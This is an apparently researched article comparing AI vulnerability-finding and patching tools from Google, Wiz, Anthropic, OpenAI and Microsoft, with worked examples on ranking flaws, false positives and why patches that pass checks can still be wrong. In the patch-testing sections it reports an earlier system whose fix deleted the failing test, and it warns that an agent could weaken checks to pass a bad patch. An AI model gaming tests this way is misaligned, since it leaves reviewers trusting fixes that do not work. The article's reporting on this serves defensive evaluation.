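In *Cloud CISO Perspectives* in July, deSouza (2026) credited defenders with "complete inside-out context", meaning that they know where their systems are, how they behave and who owns them. But Wiz's own guide warns that a company that scans only some of its machines is ranking flaws on incomplete information. If the shop hasn't installed the sensor on the wiki's server, for example, Wiz may lack data on whether the vulnerable component is running, and the shop shouldn't assume that it isn't.

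A flaw can also look unreachable when it isn't. Suppose customers can upload photos of damaged goods, and every night the website copies them to the archive server, where the file converter opens them. An attacker cannot connect to that server, but can upload a malicious photo and wait. A check during the day would find the converter idle. A continuous sensor would eventually detect it running, but the map might still mark the server as closed to the internet. The Red Agent's failure to get in would be weak evidence that the server is safe, just as a failed exploit is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless. The shop would then mistakenly put a flaw scored 9.8 at the bottom of its list.

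Even with an accurate map, a ranking that relies heavily on exposure will place *local privilege escalation* flaws low. These flaws let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more control over it, but an attacker cannot use them directly from the internet. Yet they make up 18% of exploited flaws and only 11% of all disclosed ones, according to Microsoft figures reported by Cybernews. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), the study behind those figures, recommends considering how far an attack could spread as well as exposure and the likelihood of exploitation.

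Attackers can also combine flaws that look minor. Anderson (2026) describes five flaws in the web interface of Juniper's network equipment, each with a CVSS score of 5.3, that together let an attacker run commands without logging in. In April, deSouza argued that AI agents could build such chains, and that this was quickly erasing the practical difference between a flaw that lets an outsider run commands and one that works only from inside. Wiz's attack paths are meant to show these combinations, but they can miss some if the map is incomplete.

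Google Cloud suggests that senior engineers review a small random sample of findings and use their decisions to correct the AI agents that sort the rest. The shop could draw part of that sample from the bottom of the list, where a mistake would otherwise go unnoticed until an attack. It also needs to rank flaws again when its systems change. Under CISA's deadlines, Inside Government Contracts explains, an agency can gain time by taking a system off the internet. Other changes make a flaw more urgent, so the file converter should have moved up the list the day the shop began sending it customers' photos.

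## Do rival tools only hand over lists of alerts?

Google says its competitors lack this kind of ranking. In the May announcement, deSouza wrote that "other model providers" simply hand security teams "a massive, unprioritized list of AI-generated alerts", while Google delivers prioritized fixes.

deSouza named no company. "Model providers" are firms that make AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the charge does not cover the whole security industry. Some coverage widened it. The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks with a platform*, for example, reported it as a claim about "others" in general. Microsoft also belongs in the comparison because it makes its own models as well as selling security software.

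When deSouza made the charge, Anthropic and OpenAI already offered tools that check their findings, rate them and propose fixes. Security teams do, however, have more findings than they can handle.

### How many findings there are

Microsoft counted more than 96,000 CVEs published in 2026 by mid-November, compared with roughly 40,000 in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. October's Patch Tuesday, the day Microsoft releases its monthly fixes, was the largest on record, with 1,413 CVEs, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026).

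These totals overstate the work facing any one company, because no company runs all the affected software. They also leave out most flaws in companies' own code. OpenAI says in *Codex Security now in research preview* that its scanner, Codex Security, checked more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) from beta testers in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one serious finding for every 106 commits, so a company that makes 1,000 commits a day could expect nine or ten a day. OpenAI did not say how many were false positives.

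OpenAI agrees with Google about the problem. *Daybreak* (2026), its June announcement of new security tools, said that defenders were "overwhelmed" by the number of flaws found and that patching had become the bottleneck. Both companies sell a remedy, so both have a reason to stress the problem. More independent evidence comes from Verizon, which found that organizations left most known exploited flaws at least partly unfixed in 2025.

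### The burden on open-source maintainers

The people who maintain open-source software often have less help. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Early in 2026, maintainers told OpenAI that they were getting too many poor vulnerability reports, not that they lacked reports. By June, OpenAI described them as sifting through thousands of reports, many of them false positives.

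OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a program whose first participants included Python and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. OpenAI funds security researchers to check its models' findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before anything reaches the maintainers. This suggests that the models' raw reports would create a lot of work for maintainers.

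Even with that help, repairs lag behind discoveries. OpenAI has since reported 858 issues across 41 open-source projects, 263 patches, and 143 patches that maintainers accepted. Accepted patches amount to about 17% of the issues. OpenAI does not say how many of the remaining issues are false positives, duplicates or real flaws still waiting for a fix.

### Why false positives pile up

Real flaws are rare, so a scanner that is usually right can still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose it checks a million functions, the small blocks of code that make up a program, and 100 of them are flawed. It finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions:

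- Real flaws reported: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False positives: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of findings that are real: 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9%

Only one finding in 112 is real. Checking all the findings would take one person about two and a half years, at half an hour each.

Trying to exploit each reported flaw would shorten the list. The table uses the rates from the earlier CodeMender example, where exploits worked on 56% of real flaws and appeared to work on 2% of false positives.

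| Sound functions wrongly flagged | Findings before the exploit test | Share real | Findings after the exploit test | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 real, 9,999 false | 0.9% | 50 real, 200 false | 20% |
| 0.1% | 90 real, 1,000 false | 8% | 50 real, 20 false | 71% |
| 0.01% | 90 real, 100 false | 47% | 50 real, 2 false | 96% |

In the first row, four out of five "confirmed" findings are still false, so a company cannot rely on the exploit test to make up for a scanner that flags too much. The test also sets aside 40 real flaws in every row. Ranking the findings by severity could put the most urgent findings at the top, but it would not remove any false positives.

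A customer therefore needs to know a tool's actual error rates. OpenAI reported in March that Codex Security's false-positive rate had fallen by more than 50% during testing, and that repeated scans had cut "noise" by 84% in one case. OpenAI didn't give the starting false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many false positives remain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI already offered

Anthropic put Claude Security, its code scanner, into public beta on April 30, almost four weeks before Google's announcement. In *Claude Security is now in public beta*, Anthropic wrote that the tool independently examines each finding before an analyst sees it. The analyst then gets confidence and severity ratings, steps to reproduce the flaw and instructions for a patch. Developers can open those instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and fix the flaw there.

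The product was still in beta in late November but had gained a stronger model, Claude Mythos. Enterprise customers can now scan with it without joining Anthropic's program for verified security professionals, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*. The tool recommends a patch with every finding, a person must approve the patch, and Claude marks the finding as fixed once the patch ships. Anthropic supports its claims about quality with customers' comments rather than a detection rate or false-positive rate. It does not say whether its checks include running an exploit.

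OpenAI had a similar design even earlier. In October 2025, its *Introducing Aardvark* described an agent that first drew up a *threat model*, an account of a program's security goals and design. The agent then tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox and attached a proposed patch. OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and opened a research preview in March 2026. Codex Security's threat model, which customers can edit, covers what a program does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The tool uses this model to rank findings by their likely effect on the customer's system.

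In June, OpenAI added tools to import findings from other scanners and write patches for a whole backlog. It reported that people had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed, and that automatic checks had classified over 500,000 as fixed. Those numbers are evidence that customers fix what the tool finds, but OpenAI did not say how many of the fixes Codex wrote. By late November, OpenAI also offered a service that scans and patches code remotely, which its *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* advertises as going from findings to fixes "at the push of a button".

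### Microsoft's MDASH

deSouza's description came closer to fitting Microsoft's MDASH, though only in part. When Microsoft introduced it on May 12, in *Defense at AI speed* (2026), a small set of customers was testing it privately. More than 100 specialized agents search the code. A second group argues for and against each finding, the system merges duplicates, and it then tries to trigger the flaws that remain. That is far from an unfiltered list, but the five stages Microsoft described ended with proof of a flaw, not a patch.

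Microsoft filled much of that gap within weeks. In early June it expanded the preview and connected MDASH to Defender, its product for detecting and managing threats. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) reported that a separate link between Defender and GitHub's code scanner adds facts such as internet exposure and data sensitivity to findings. Developers can then have GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, write a fix. Microsoft explained later that month in *Beyond the benchmark* that MDASH's own findings also go to GitHub and Defender. MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner* reported that in September Microsoft offered a preview to selected US government customers.

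| Product | How it confirms findings | How it ranks them | Who writes the patch | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Separate checks challenge each finding | Severity | Claude, with human approval | Public beta from April 30 |
| Codex Security | Tries to trigger likely flaws in a sandbox | Likely effect on the customer's system | Codex, with human review | Research preview from March |
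| MDASH | Agents debate each finding, then try to trigger the flaw | Threat data and signals from running systems, in Defender | GitHub Copilot | Private preview from May 12, expanded in June |

All three makers therefore offer more than a list of alerts. Google also trailed two of them on repairs, the feature it emphasized. On May 27, Claude Enterprise customers and Codex Security's preview users could already get proposed patches, while ordinary Google customers had to wait until July to try CodeMender.

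### What a filtered list leaves out

Microsoft has published more test results than Anthropic or OpenAI. In one test, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a practice driver, with no false positives. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. But this was a single run on a small program, and the arithmetic above shows why the result might not carry over to a codebase with a million functions.

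Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people had since confirmed. It found 96% of 28 flaws in one component and all 7 in the other. The 96% result depended partly on an add-on that Microsoft's engineers wrote for that component, so a customer without such an add-on might find a smaller share.

By June, MDASH scored 96.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws that Google also uses. Microsoft counted any crash as a success, even if MDASH had triggered a flaw other than the intended one. The benchmark also cannot measure false positives on code without flaws, because every task contains a real flaw.

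Microsoft's study of the 52 failures is more useful for judging deSouza's charge. MDASH's scan missed the flaw in only 8 cases, and the other 44 failures came after the scan. In 10 of those, the agents that check findings dismissed a real flaw as a false positive, and in the remaining 34 MDASH could not build a working exploit. In one case, the scanning agent found a memory error but described it so vaguely that the checking agents could not determine how it would occur and rejected it.

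A long list of alerts wastes people's time, but it may contain flaws that a stricter tool would leave out. Google's CodeMender, for example, can dismiss a real flaw that it fails to confirm. A company that wants a short list should still ask what happens to the findings left off it.

### What Wiz adds, and who else can use it

A better argument for Google than the one deSouza made is that a tool that reads only source code lacks Wiz's view of live systems. In the online shop's parcel-tracking page, for example, Claude Security might find the code that fetches any web address a visitor enters. But that code would not show that the server's cloud account can read every invoice, which made the flaw the shop's most urgent.

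OpenAI says Codex Security checks whether vulnerable code is "reachable", which can mean either that a user's input can get to the faulty line when the program runs or that a stranger can connect to the machine. Wiz checks both. The shop could describe its network in Codex Security's threat model and give the tool a running test copy of the program, but somebody would have to keep the description and the copy up to date, whereas Wiz reads the live settings.

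This argument is weaker against Microsoft, which has its own view of customers' systems. On November 17, Microsoft (2026) announced the general availability of Perception, a set of security agents that it divides into red, blue and green teams, much as Wiz does. The red agents test possible attack paths, and the green ones pick out the most important weaknesses and coordinate repairs. Business Standard reported that this ranking covers Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Microsoft's. Neither Google nor Microsoft has published a test that would show whose ranking is better.

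Wiz's customers can also combine its map with another company's model, without using CodeMender. The Green Agent can send its repair plan to an outside coding agent. Wiz's *Closing the Security Gap in the Age of Agentic Coding* gives an example in which Claude receives the plan and submits a fix for review. Developers can also bring Wiz's findings, with the attack path and repair advice, into the coding tools they already use.

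Wiz has done the same inside its own product. The Red Agent ran partly on Claude during its preview. Anthropic's April announcement names Wiz among the companies building Claude Opus 4.7 into their tools, though it does not mention the Red Agent. OpenAI listed Wiz as a partner in June. Microsoft has tested MDASH with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the lasting advantage comes from the system around the model rather than any single model.

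Montenegro and Ashley (2026), two analysts at the research firm Futurum, made a narrower version of deSouza's criticism the day after the launch. In *Can Google's AI Threat Defense Set the Pace for Enterprise Cyber Defense?*, they wrote that the AI labs provide raw capability and leave security vendors and customers to fit it into their operations. That fairly describes their two examples, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which give approved organizations access to a powerful model, but it is less fair to Claude Security and Codex Security, which their comparison leaves out.

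Montenegro and Ashley thought Google's plan to do that fitting itself was more ambitious and harder to carry out. They warned that Wiz might show problems on every cloud while automatic repairs worked fully only on Google's. They also doubted that developers who prefer other companies' coding tools would switch. Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies, including some in the article, but these doubts do not obviously favor any of them. Wiz's connections to outside coding agents partly address the concern about developers, but they also make it easier for a customer to buy Wiz without CodeMender.

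## How CodeMender writes and tests a patch

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also offer AI-written patches, so CodeMender's value depends largely on how well it tests the patches it writes. A developer asks for one by running the command `cm fix` on a finding. Google Cloud documents four steps:

1. *Draft.* The agent on Google's servers writes a candidate patch.
2. *Apply.* CodeMender applies the candidate to a copy of the source code in a sandbox on the customer's machine.
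3. *Build and test.* It compiles the patched program and runs the project's own tests.
4. *Attack again.* It reruns the exploit that earlier proved the flaw was real. This time the exploit should fail.

If the patch passes, CodeMender adds it to the developer's working copy of the code.

### What the four steps catch and miss

CodeMender checks nothing in the first step, and its draft patch may be based on a wrong assumption about how the program should behave. Developers can reduce that risk by adding instructions that specify, for example, which existing function to use for permission checks.

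Applying the draft to a copy protects the developer's files. It also reveals whether the patch fits the current code, which it may not if, for example, a colleague has since edited the same lines, but it doesn't show whether the patch works. Until November 10, patches could also fail to apply for reasons unrelated to their quality, in large repositories and in projects that mix Windows and Unix line endings, according to Google's notes in Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

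The third step runs the build and test command that the developer entered in CodeMender's settings, so it catches only errors that the project's own compiler and tests can detect. For example, a Java or C++ compiler rejects a misspelled variable name. Python usually raises an error for one only when the program reaches that line, so a Python project needs a test that runs the line.

Rerunning the exploit is the most direct way to test whether the patch removed the flaw. A successful exploit shows that the flaw remains, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the patch may have broken the whole page or closed only one of several routes to the flaw.

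Suppose the invoicing program has one relevant test, which checks that customers can open their own invoices. The table shows how four possible patches would perform.

| Patch | Test | Exploit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells the name of the field for the invoice's owner, so every invoice page crashes | Fails | Fails | Nobody can open an invoice |
| Checks ownership on the web page but not for PDF downloads | Passes | Fails | Strangers can still download invoices |
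| Lets only the owner open an invoice | Passes | Fails | The shop's accountants lose access |
| Lets the owner and the accountants open it, on the page and as a PDF | Passes | Fails | None |

The exploit fails against all four patches, so running it doesn't show which one is good. The test catches the crash, but the incomplete patch and the one that locks out the accountants pass every check. The program's maker could prevent both mistakes by writing tests for PDF downloads and accountants' access, or by telling CodeMender about them when running `cm fix`.

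When the platform launched, Help Net Security reported that it generates tests to verify each fix. But Google Cloud mentions only the project's own tests and the exploit in its four steps, so CodeMender may not fill gaps in a customer's tests.

An agent could also get a bad patch through by weakening the checks. On October 5, Google Cloud stopped CodeMender's agent from editing build definitions, automated pipelines and certain other settings unless they are part of the flaw. The restriction does not cover test files, which some good patches have to change, so a reviewer should look closely at any test the agent edits.

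Google has tightened the third step since the preview began. Since September 24, CodeMender has marked a finding as FIXED only after the build and tests succeed. A company with older patches should rerun its tests on them. According to Releasebot, the build command began running inside the sandbox only on November 11, although Google had already described it as running there in earlier instructions. The sandbox matters because a build can execute code that a model has just written.

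### The LLM judge and repeated attempts

Google also uses an *LLM judge*, a language model that evaluates another model's output, which might detect that the accountants are locked out. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a judge that compares the original code with the patched code and looks for regressions. If it finds one, the agent uses its comments to revise the patch.

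Gerstenhaber and Viernickel wrote in July that the commercial version also uses a judge. The four steps documented for `cm fix` don't include it, so it is unclear when the judge runs or whether it can block a patch.

Google Cloud says the judge checks for "program equivalence". A security patch has to change how the program responds to an attack, so the term must mean that the patch removes the flaw without changing what the program is supposed to do.

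To check that, the judge needs information about what the program's developers intended. The old invoicing code let every logged-in user open every invoice. A judge could detect that the owner-only patch would block both strangers and accountants, but it would need more information to determine that only the strangers should lose access. That information might be elsewhere in the code, such as in a list of the accountants' permissions, or in the developer's instructions.

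A judge can consider cases that no test covers. But it can misunderstand the program, and it may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the patch, especially if the same model does both jobs.

The agent can also learn from a failed build or test. Suppose its first draft is the one with the misspelled field:

1. The client runs the tests and sends back the error message, which says that the field does not exist.
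2. The agent searches the code for the correct name.
3. It revises the patch, and the client runs the checks again.

In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the research version recovered in this way from a compilation error that its own change had caused. In another, it revised a function after the judge found that it no longer did the same job. Google Cloud describes the commercial agent's method as "iterative" too.

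If the sandbox fails partway through, CodeMender now retries in a new one. Since November 16, customers have also been able to set a time limit for `cm fix`, so that it does not keep working indefinitely on a patch it cannot get right.

### The analysis tools

In October 2025, Popa and Flynn listed five techniques that the research version used to investigate flaws and check patches:

- *Static analysis* examines code without running it. It could follow an invoice number from the web address to the database and find no ownership check along the way.
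- *Dynamic analysis* observes a program while it runs, for example to see which parts of memory it reads and writes.
- *Fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes.
- *Differential testing* gives two versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results. The old and patched invoicing programs should respond differently only to people who are not allowed to see an invoice.
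- *SMT solvers* (short for satisfiability modulo theories) work out whether any values can satisfy a set of mathematical and logical conditions. They can find rare inputs that random testing would probably miss.

Suppose a program accepts a file only if its stated length plus 16 is at most 1,000. The program stores the sum as a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 4,294,967,295. If an attacker states a length of 4,294,967,290, adding 16 gives 10, and the program accepts the file.

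Only the 16 highest lengths get past the check this way, so a fuzzer that picked lengths at random would find one about once in 268 million tries. An SMT solver could calculate one directly from the conditions.

The commercial product's documentation confirms some of these techniques. Google Cloud's product page says CodeMender traces control flows (the orders in which instructions can run) and the paths that data takes, both typical of static analysis. Its vulnerability management guide says tests "might include" dynamic analysis and fuzzing, so CodeMender may not use them on every patch. Neither page names differential testing or SMT solvers, so customers can't assume that CodeMender uses them, although it may.

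### From a crash to its cause

A program often crashes in a different part of the code from the mistake that caused it. In one of DeepMind's examples, the crash report showed a *heap buffer overflow*, which is a buffer overflow in memory the program requests as it runs, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements.

XML is a text format in which elements can contain other elements. A program that reads XML, called a parser, can keep the names of open elements in a *stack*, a list from which it always removes the newest item first. The parser adds a name when an element opens and removes it when the element closes.

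A mistake in this process could cause an overflow. For example, a hypothetical parser has room for 100 names on its stack but never removes the name of an element that opens and closes in a single tag, such as a line break. A paragraph with 100 line breaks should need at most two names on the stack at once, but this parser would add 101, and the last one would overflow the stack.

A developer who looked only at the crash might enlarge the stack to hold 1,000 names. The original exploit would then fail, so the patch could pass all four of CodeMender's steps, but an attacker could still overflow the stack by adding more line breaks. Refusing to add names to a full stack would stop the overflow, but the parser would then reject some valid documents. The correct patch removes each line break's name from the stack when the element closes.

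In DeepMind's example, CodeMender's agent found the real cause using a code search tool and a debugger, which lets it inspect a running program. The final patch changed only a few lines. In the made-up parser, the debugger would show 100 names on the stack just before the overflow, when there should be only one. The agent could then search for every place that adds or removes a name and find the missing removal.

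Another of DeepMind's examples involved an object's *lifetime*, the period during which a program may safely use the object's memory. The project used a custom system to generate some of its C code, and CodeMender changed that system. If it had edited only the generated code, the flaw could have returned the next time the system ran.

Google now uses CodeMender in a similar way on crashes found by OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source projects. Google's *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that OSS-Fuzz sends the crash details and relevant code to CodeMender, which investigates several possible causes in parallel before writing a patch. OSS-Fuzz has delivered these patches since July for memory errors in C and C++ projects. Google's engineers review each patch during the beta, and Google sends none to projects that prohibit AI-written code.

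### Making C code safer before anyone finds a flaw

DeepMind has also used CodeMender to protect code against flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, CodeMender added `-fbounds-safety` annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image compression library. These annotations give the compiler information about the size of data in memory.

A pointer in C contains the address of some data but not its size. If a program sets aside room for 256 values and writes to position 300, C normally doesn't prevent this, and the program may overwrite something else in memory.

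An annotation can specify that a buffer holds only 256 values. The compiler then adds checks to the finished program, so an attempt to write to position 300 stops the program before it overwrites anything.

CVE-2023-4863 was a heap buffer overflow in libwebp. An attacker used it as part of an iPhone attack that required no action from the victim, known as a "zero-click" attack. Popa and Flynn wrote that the annotations would have made this flaw and most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts of the library unexploitable, because the compiler's checks would have caught the memory error.

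"Unexploitable" here means an attacker could not use the overflow to run code, though a malicious image might still crash the program that opened it. Popa and Flynn base the claim on how the checks work, and did not report running the original attack against the annotated library.

CodeMender uses much the same loop for this work as for ordinary patches, but it has no exploit to rerun because it isn't fixing a particular flaw. It relies on compiler errors, the library's tests and the LLM judge to catch its mistakes. In one example, it had to resolve a compiler error about a pointer named `bit_depths`.

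Customers may find this kind of work harder to request, because the documented form of `cm fix` starts with a finding, and a library with no known flaws has no findings.

### Translation into a memory-safe language

Translating C code into a memory-safe language such as Rust is a much larger change than annotating it, but it can prevent more kinds of flaw. For example, Rust's compiler rejects most code that would use memory after the program has released it, a lifetime error that bounds checks do not address.

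The evidence that CodeMender can rewrite older code in memory-safe languages is limited. Help Net Security reported at launch that it works with Wiz and Antigravity, Google's programming tool, to do this. But neither DeepMind's examples from October 2025 nor Google Cloud's instructions for `cm fix` include such a rewrite.

Google Cloud is more cautious in its own advice to customers. It recommends looking first for an existing memory-safe replacement and, if there isn't one, considering a rewrite as a longer-term project. In the meantime, customers can run the old program in a sandbox to limit what an attacker could do with it.

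### What the Green Agent adds

In AI Threat Defense, Wiz's Green Agent investigates the cloud settings that CodeMender cannot see in the source code, and writes a repair plan.

According to Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent*, the agent traces a problem through cloud resources, permissions, network routes and code changes. It then recommends fixing or ignoring the problem and gives a confidence score. It also identifies the owner and suggests specific changes.

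For the online shop's parcel-tracking page, which fetches any web address a visitor enters, the process might look like this:

1. The Green Agent finds the page's repository and the developer responsible for it.
2. It reports that an attacker could use the page to get credentials for an account that can read every invoice.
3. It recommends that the page fetch only the delivery companies' addresses, and that the shop reduce the account's permissions.
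4. It alerts the shop's staff through their ticketing system and sends the plan to CodeMender.
5. CodeMender writes and tests the change to the page, then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the main code.

Reducing the account's permissions may require a separate change to the cloud settings, for which the Green Agent can supply the commands.

If a fix might interrupt a public service, the Green Agent marks that step as suggested or optional and explains how to undo it. It also considers how the company handled similar problems before. This could save time, but if the company wrongly ignored an earlier warning, the agent might recommend ignoring the next one too.

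When Wiz Code finds a problem in a baseline scan, the Green Agent can write the patch itself instead of sending the repair to CodeMender. Google Cloud documents the four steps only for `cm fix`, so the Green Agent's own patches may not go through the same tests.

### How a developer approves the patch

When a developer uses CodeMender directly, it presents the patch as a *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. By default, CodeMender asks for permission before changing each file. The developer can then inspect the whole change, prepare it for the repository or discard all of CodeMender's changes from that session. With Wiz, the developer reviews the pull request instead.

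Google Cloud says that CodeMender does not commit patches to the repository by itself, and that a developer must approve them first. But customers can turn off the permission requests so that CodeMender changes the working files without asking. They could also write their own automation to commit and merge the result.

The repository's own rules therefore have to enforce the review. Google Cloud advises customers to require approval from authorized colleagues, preferably humans, and to make that requirement impossible to bypass. The reviewer of the invoicing patch should ask who else needs to open invoices, because the automated checks may not have tested whether accountants still can.

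### The record of who wrote what

At launch, Help Net Security reported that the platform would label patched libraries in the repository and in live systems, and record which model generated each fix and when. If a company later discovered that one model's patches often failed to account for PDF downloads, for example, it could use these records to find and check that model's other patches.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, CodeMender can use the session database on the developer's machine to produce reports that include the full text of each patch. The instructions for these reports do not mention the model's name.

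CodeMender also keeps a log of the tools its agent uses, but a bug prevented sandboxed sessions from writing to it until October 21. Because the sandbox had been on by default since August 12, logs from that period may have gaps.

CodeMender may not write a patch with the model the developer chose. According to Google Cloud, if the safety restrictions in Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon block a request, CodeMender retries it with 3.8 Flash Cyber, or with the ordinary 3.8 Flash if the customer doesn't have access to the Cyber version. A company that recorded only the developer's choice could credit Carbon with a patch that 3.8 Flash wrote.

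Google deletes its own session data within seven days, and a developer can erase the local records with a single command. A company that wants a lasting record should save CodeMender's reports and name the model in the note with each code change. If the company cannot tell whether CodeMender switched models, it should record that in the note too.

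## How reliable AI-written security patches are

A patch can pass every check CodeMender runs and still be wrong. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available checks. In *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a patch-writing system, this means that the known exploit fails and the program's tests succeed. A *correct* patch removes the cause of the flaw and keeps the program's intended behavior. A plausible but incorrect patch puts a customer at risk because the customer will treat the flaw as fixed.

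### How one missing character can leave a flaw open

Suppose the invoicing program keeps each customer's invoices in a folder named after the customer's number. This Python function sends a file to the logged-in customer:

```python
def download(customer, filename):
    folder = f"/invoices/{customer}"
    path = os.path.realpath(f"{folder}/{filename}")
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

Customer 7 asks for `march.pdf` and gets `/invoices/7/march.pdf`. But `..` in a file path means "go up one folder", so customer 7 can also ask for `../8/march.pdf`. The `realpath` function turns that into `/invoices/8/march.pdf`, and the program sends customer 8's invoice. An agent fixes this by adding a check before the last line:

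```python
    if not path.startswith(folder):
        raise PermissionError
```

The exploit now fails, because `/invoices/8/march.pdf` doesn't start with `/invoices/7`. Customer 7 can still open their own invoices, so the program's test passes too. But if customer 7 asks for `../72/march.pdf`, the path becomes `/invoices/72/march.pdf`. That path also starts with `/invoices/7`, so the program sends customer 72's invoice. The correct check is that the path starts with `folder + "/"`. Rerunning the original exploit wouldn't reveal the missing slash, but a new exploit aimed at customer 72 would.

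People make this mistake too. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes almost the same check in plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use in their builds. Its developers added the check in 2016 to stop archives from writing files outside their own folder, and didn't correct it until 2025.

### What Google has reported

Google's best-known figure is the 72 CodeMender fixes that open-source projects had accepted by October 2025. Popa and Flynn wrote that this took six months and that the largest project had 4.5 million lines of code. The figure is good evidence that CodeMender can write patches that maintainers want, but not of how often it succeeds, because Popa and Flynn did not report how many patches it attempted. The success rate would be 90% if it attempted 80 and 10% if it attempted 720. Google's researchers also reviewed each patch and rejected some before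 maintainers saw them, which a customer's own developers would have to do themselves.

Collinear AI (2026) launched CWE-Bench, a patching benchmark with private tasks covering 54 types of weakness, on September 2. The same day, Google reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber solved 47.2% of the tasks on the first try, compared with 47.8% for a leading model that it did not name. The two models performed about equally, each failing more than half the tasks, but Google's was much cheaper to run.

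Newer models score higher. On version 2 of CWE-Bench, Google DeepMind lists 70.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, 67.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 66.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Neon still failed 29% of the tasks, and some of the rise since September could come from changes to the benchmark.

Google also reported that 3.8 Flash Cyber gave its Chrome security team 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. Out of 100 flaws, that could mean 26 correct patches compared with the other models' 10, or 78 compared with their 30. Google did not give the number of flaws, name the other models or explain how the team judged a patch correct. Ordinary customers cannot use 3.8 Flash Cyber.

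Customers' statements are weaker evidence because Google chose which ones to publish. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel quoted three companies when the preview opened in July. Robinhood's head of security operations commented on patch quality, praising CodeMender's fixes for not disrupting the company's business logic. The statements from Salesforce and Palo Alto Networks were more general, and none of the three included a figure. The 95% cut that Thales mentioned was in the time it took to find flaws, not to fix them. In the same statement, which Help Net Security published, Thales said it kept repairs under human oversight.

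*AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) describes an earlier Google system that fixed 15% of a class of bugs found during testing. Reviewers rejected 10% to 20% of its patches in the first round, even though those patches had passed the automated tests. One proposed fix deleted the failing test. Models have improved too much since then for these rates to apply to CodeMender, and Popa and Flynn gave no rejection rate for it.

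### How often the checks pass a wrong patch

The outside experiment closest to CodeMender's method used flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two fairly simple agents the competition's 63 planted flaws and a working exploit for each. As with CodeMender, the patched program had to build and pass its tests, and the exploit had to fail. Two experts then read the patches that passed these checks.

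Claude Code produced patches that passed the checks for 53 flaws, but the experts found that it had not correctly fixed 20 of them (38%). The other agent, MultiRetrieval, produced passing patches for 57 flaws and had not correctly fixed 26 (46%). Some patches hid the symptom, and others changed what the program did. In an image library, for example, one patch stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges.

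Both agents used models from 2025. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested newer ones, running 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They checked each patch in three ways:

- They generated other inputs that triggered the same flaw and checked that none of them still worked.
- They ran harmless inputs and compared the results with those from a patch they had checked by hand.
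- They ran the project's own tests.

On average, the agents stopped the original exploit in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45.3%. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the exploits and solved 59.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, formerly CodeMender's default model, stopped 77.9% and solved 44.1%, though it ran in a different harness, OpenHands. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's score by only about two percentage points.

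Shen and colleagues deliberately made PatchBench hard by choosing flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so agents probably do better on a typical flaw. However, the checks missed some mistakes. When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed every check, they found that 7.1% left part of the cause in place.

Iranmanesh and colleagues took a more direct approach and attacked the patches. Their system, P2Patch, works in a loop:

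1. One agent writes an exploit for a known flaw.
2. A second agent patches the program until that exploit fails.
3. The first agent attacks the patched program, looking for another way to use the same flaw.
4. If it succeeds, the second agent has to block the new exploit as well, and the loop repeats up to four times.

In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already stopped the first exploit. Some of these second exploits may have been close variations on the first, so Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the share with a truly different exploit. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger model might have written better patches or found more ways around them.

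| Study | What the patches had already passed | Share that then failed | How researchers found the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Build, exploit and tests | 38% and 46% for two simple agents | Review by two experts |
| Shen and colleagues | Original exploit | 39% for the best agent, about 45% on average | More exploits, harmless inputs and tests |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | First exploit | Up to 41% | A new attack on the patched program |

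The top row is the most relevant to CodeMender because the patches in it had passed checks similar to CodeMender's. In the other two rows, the project's tests might have caught some of the bad patches.

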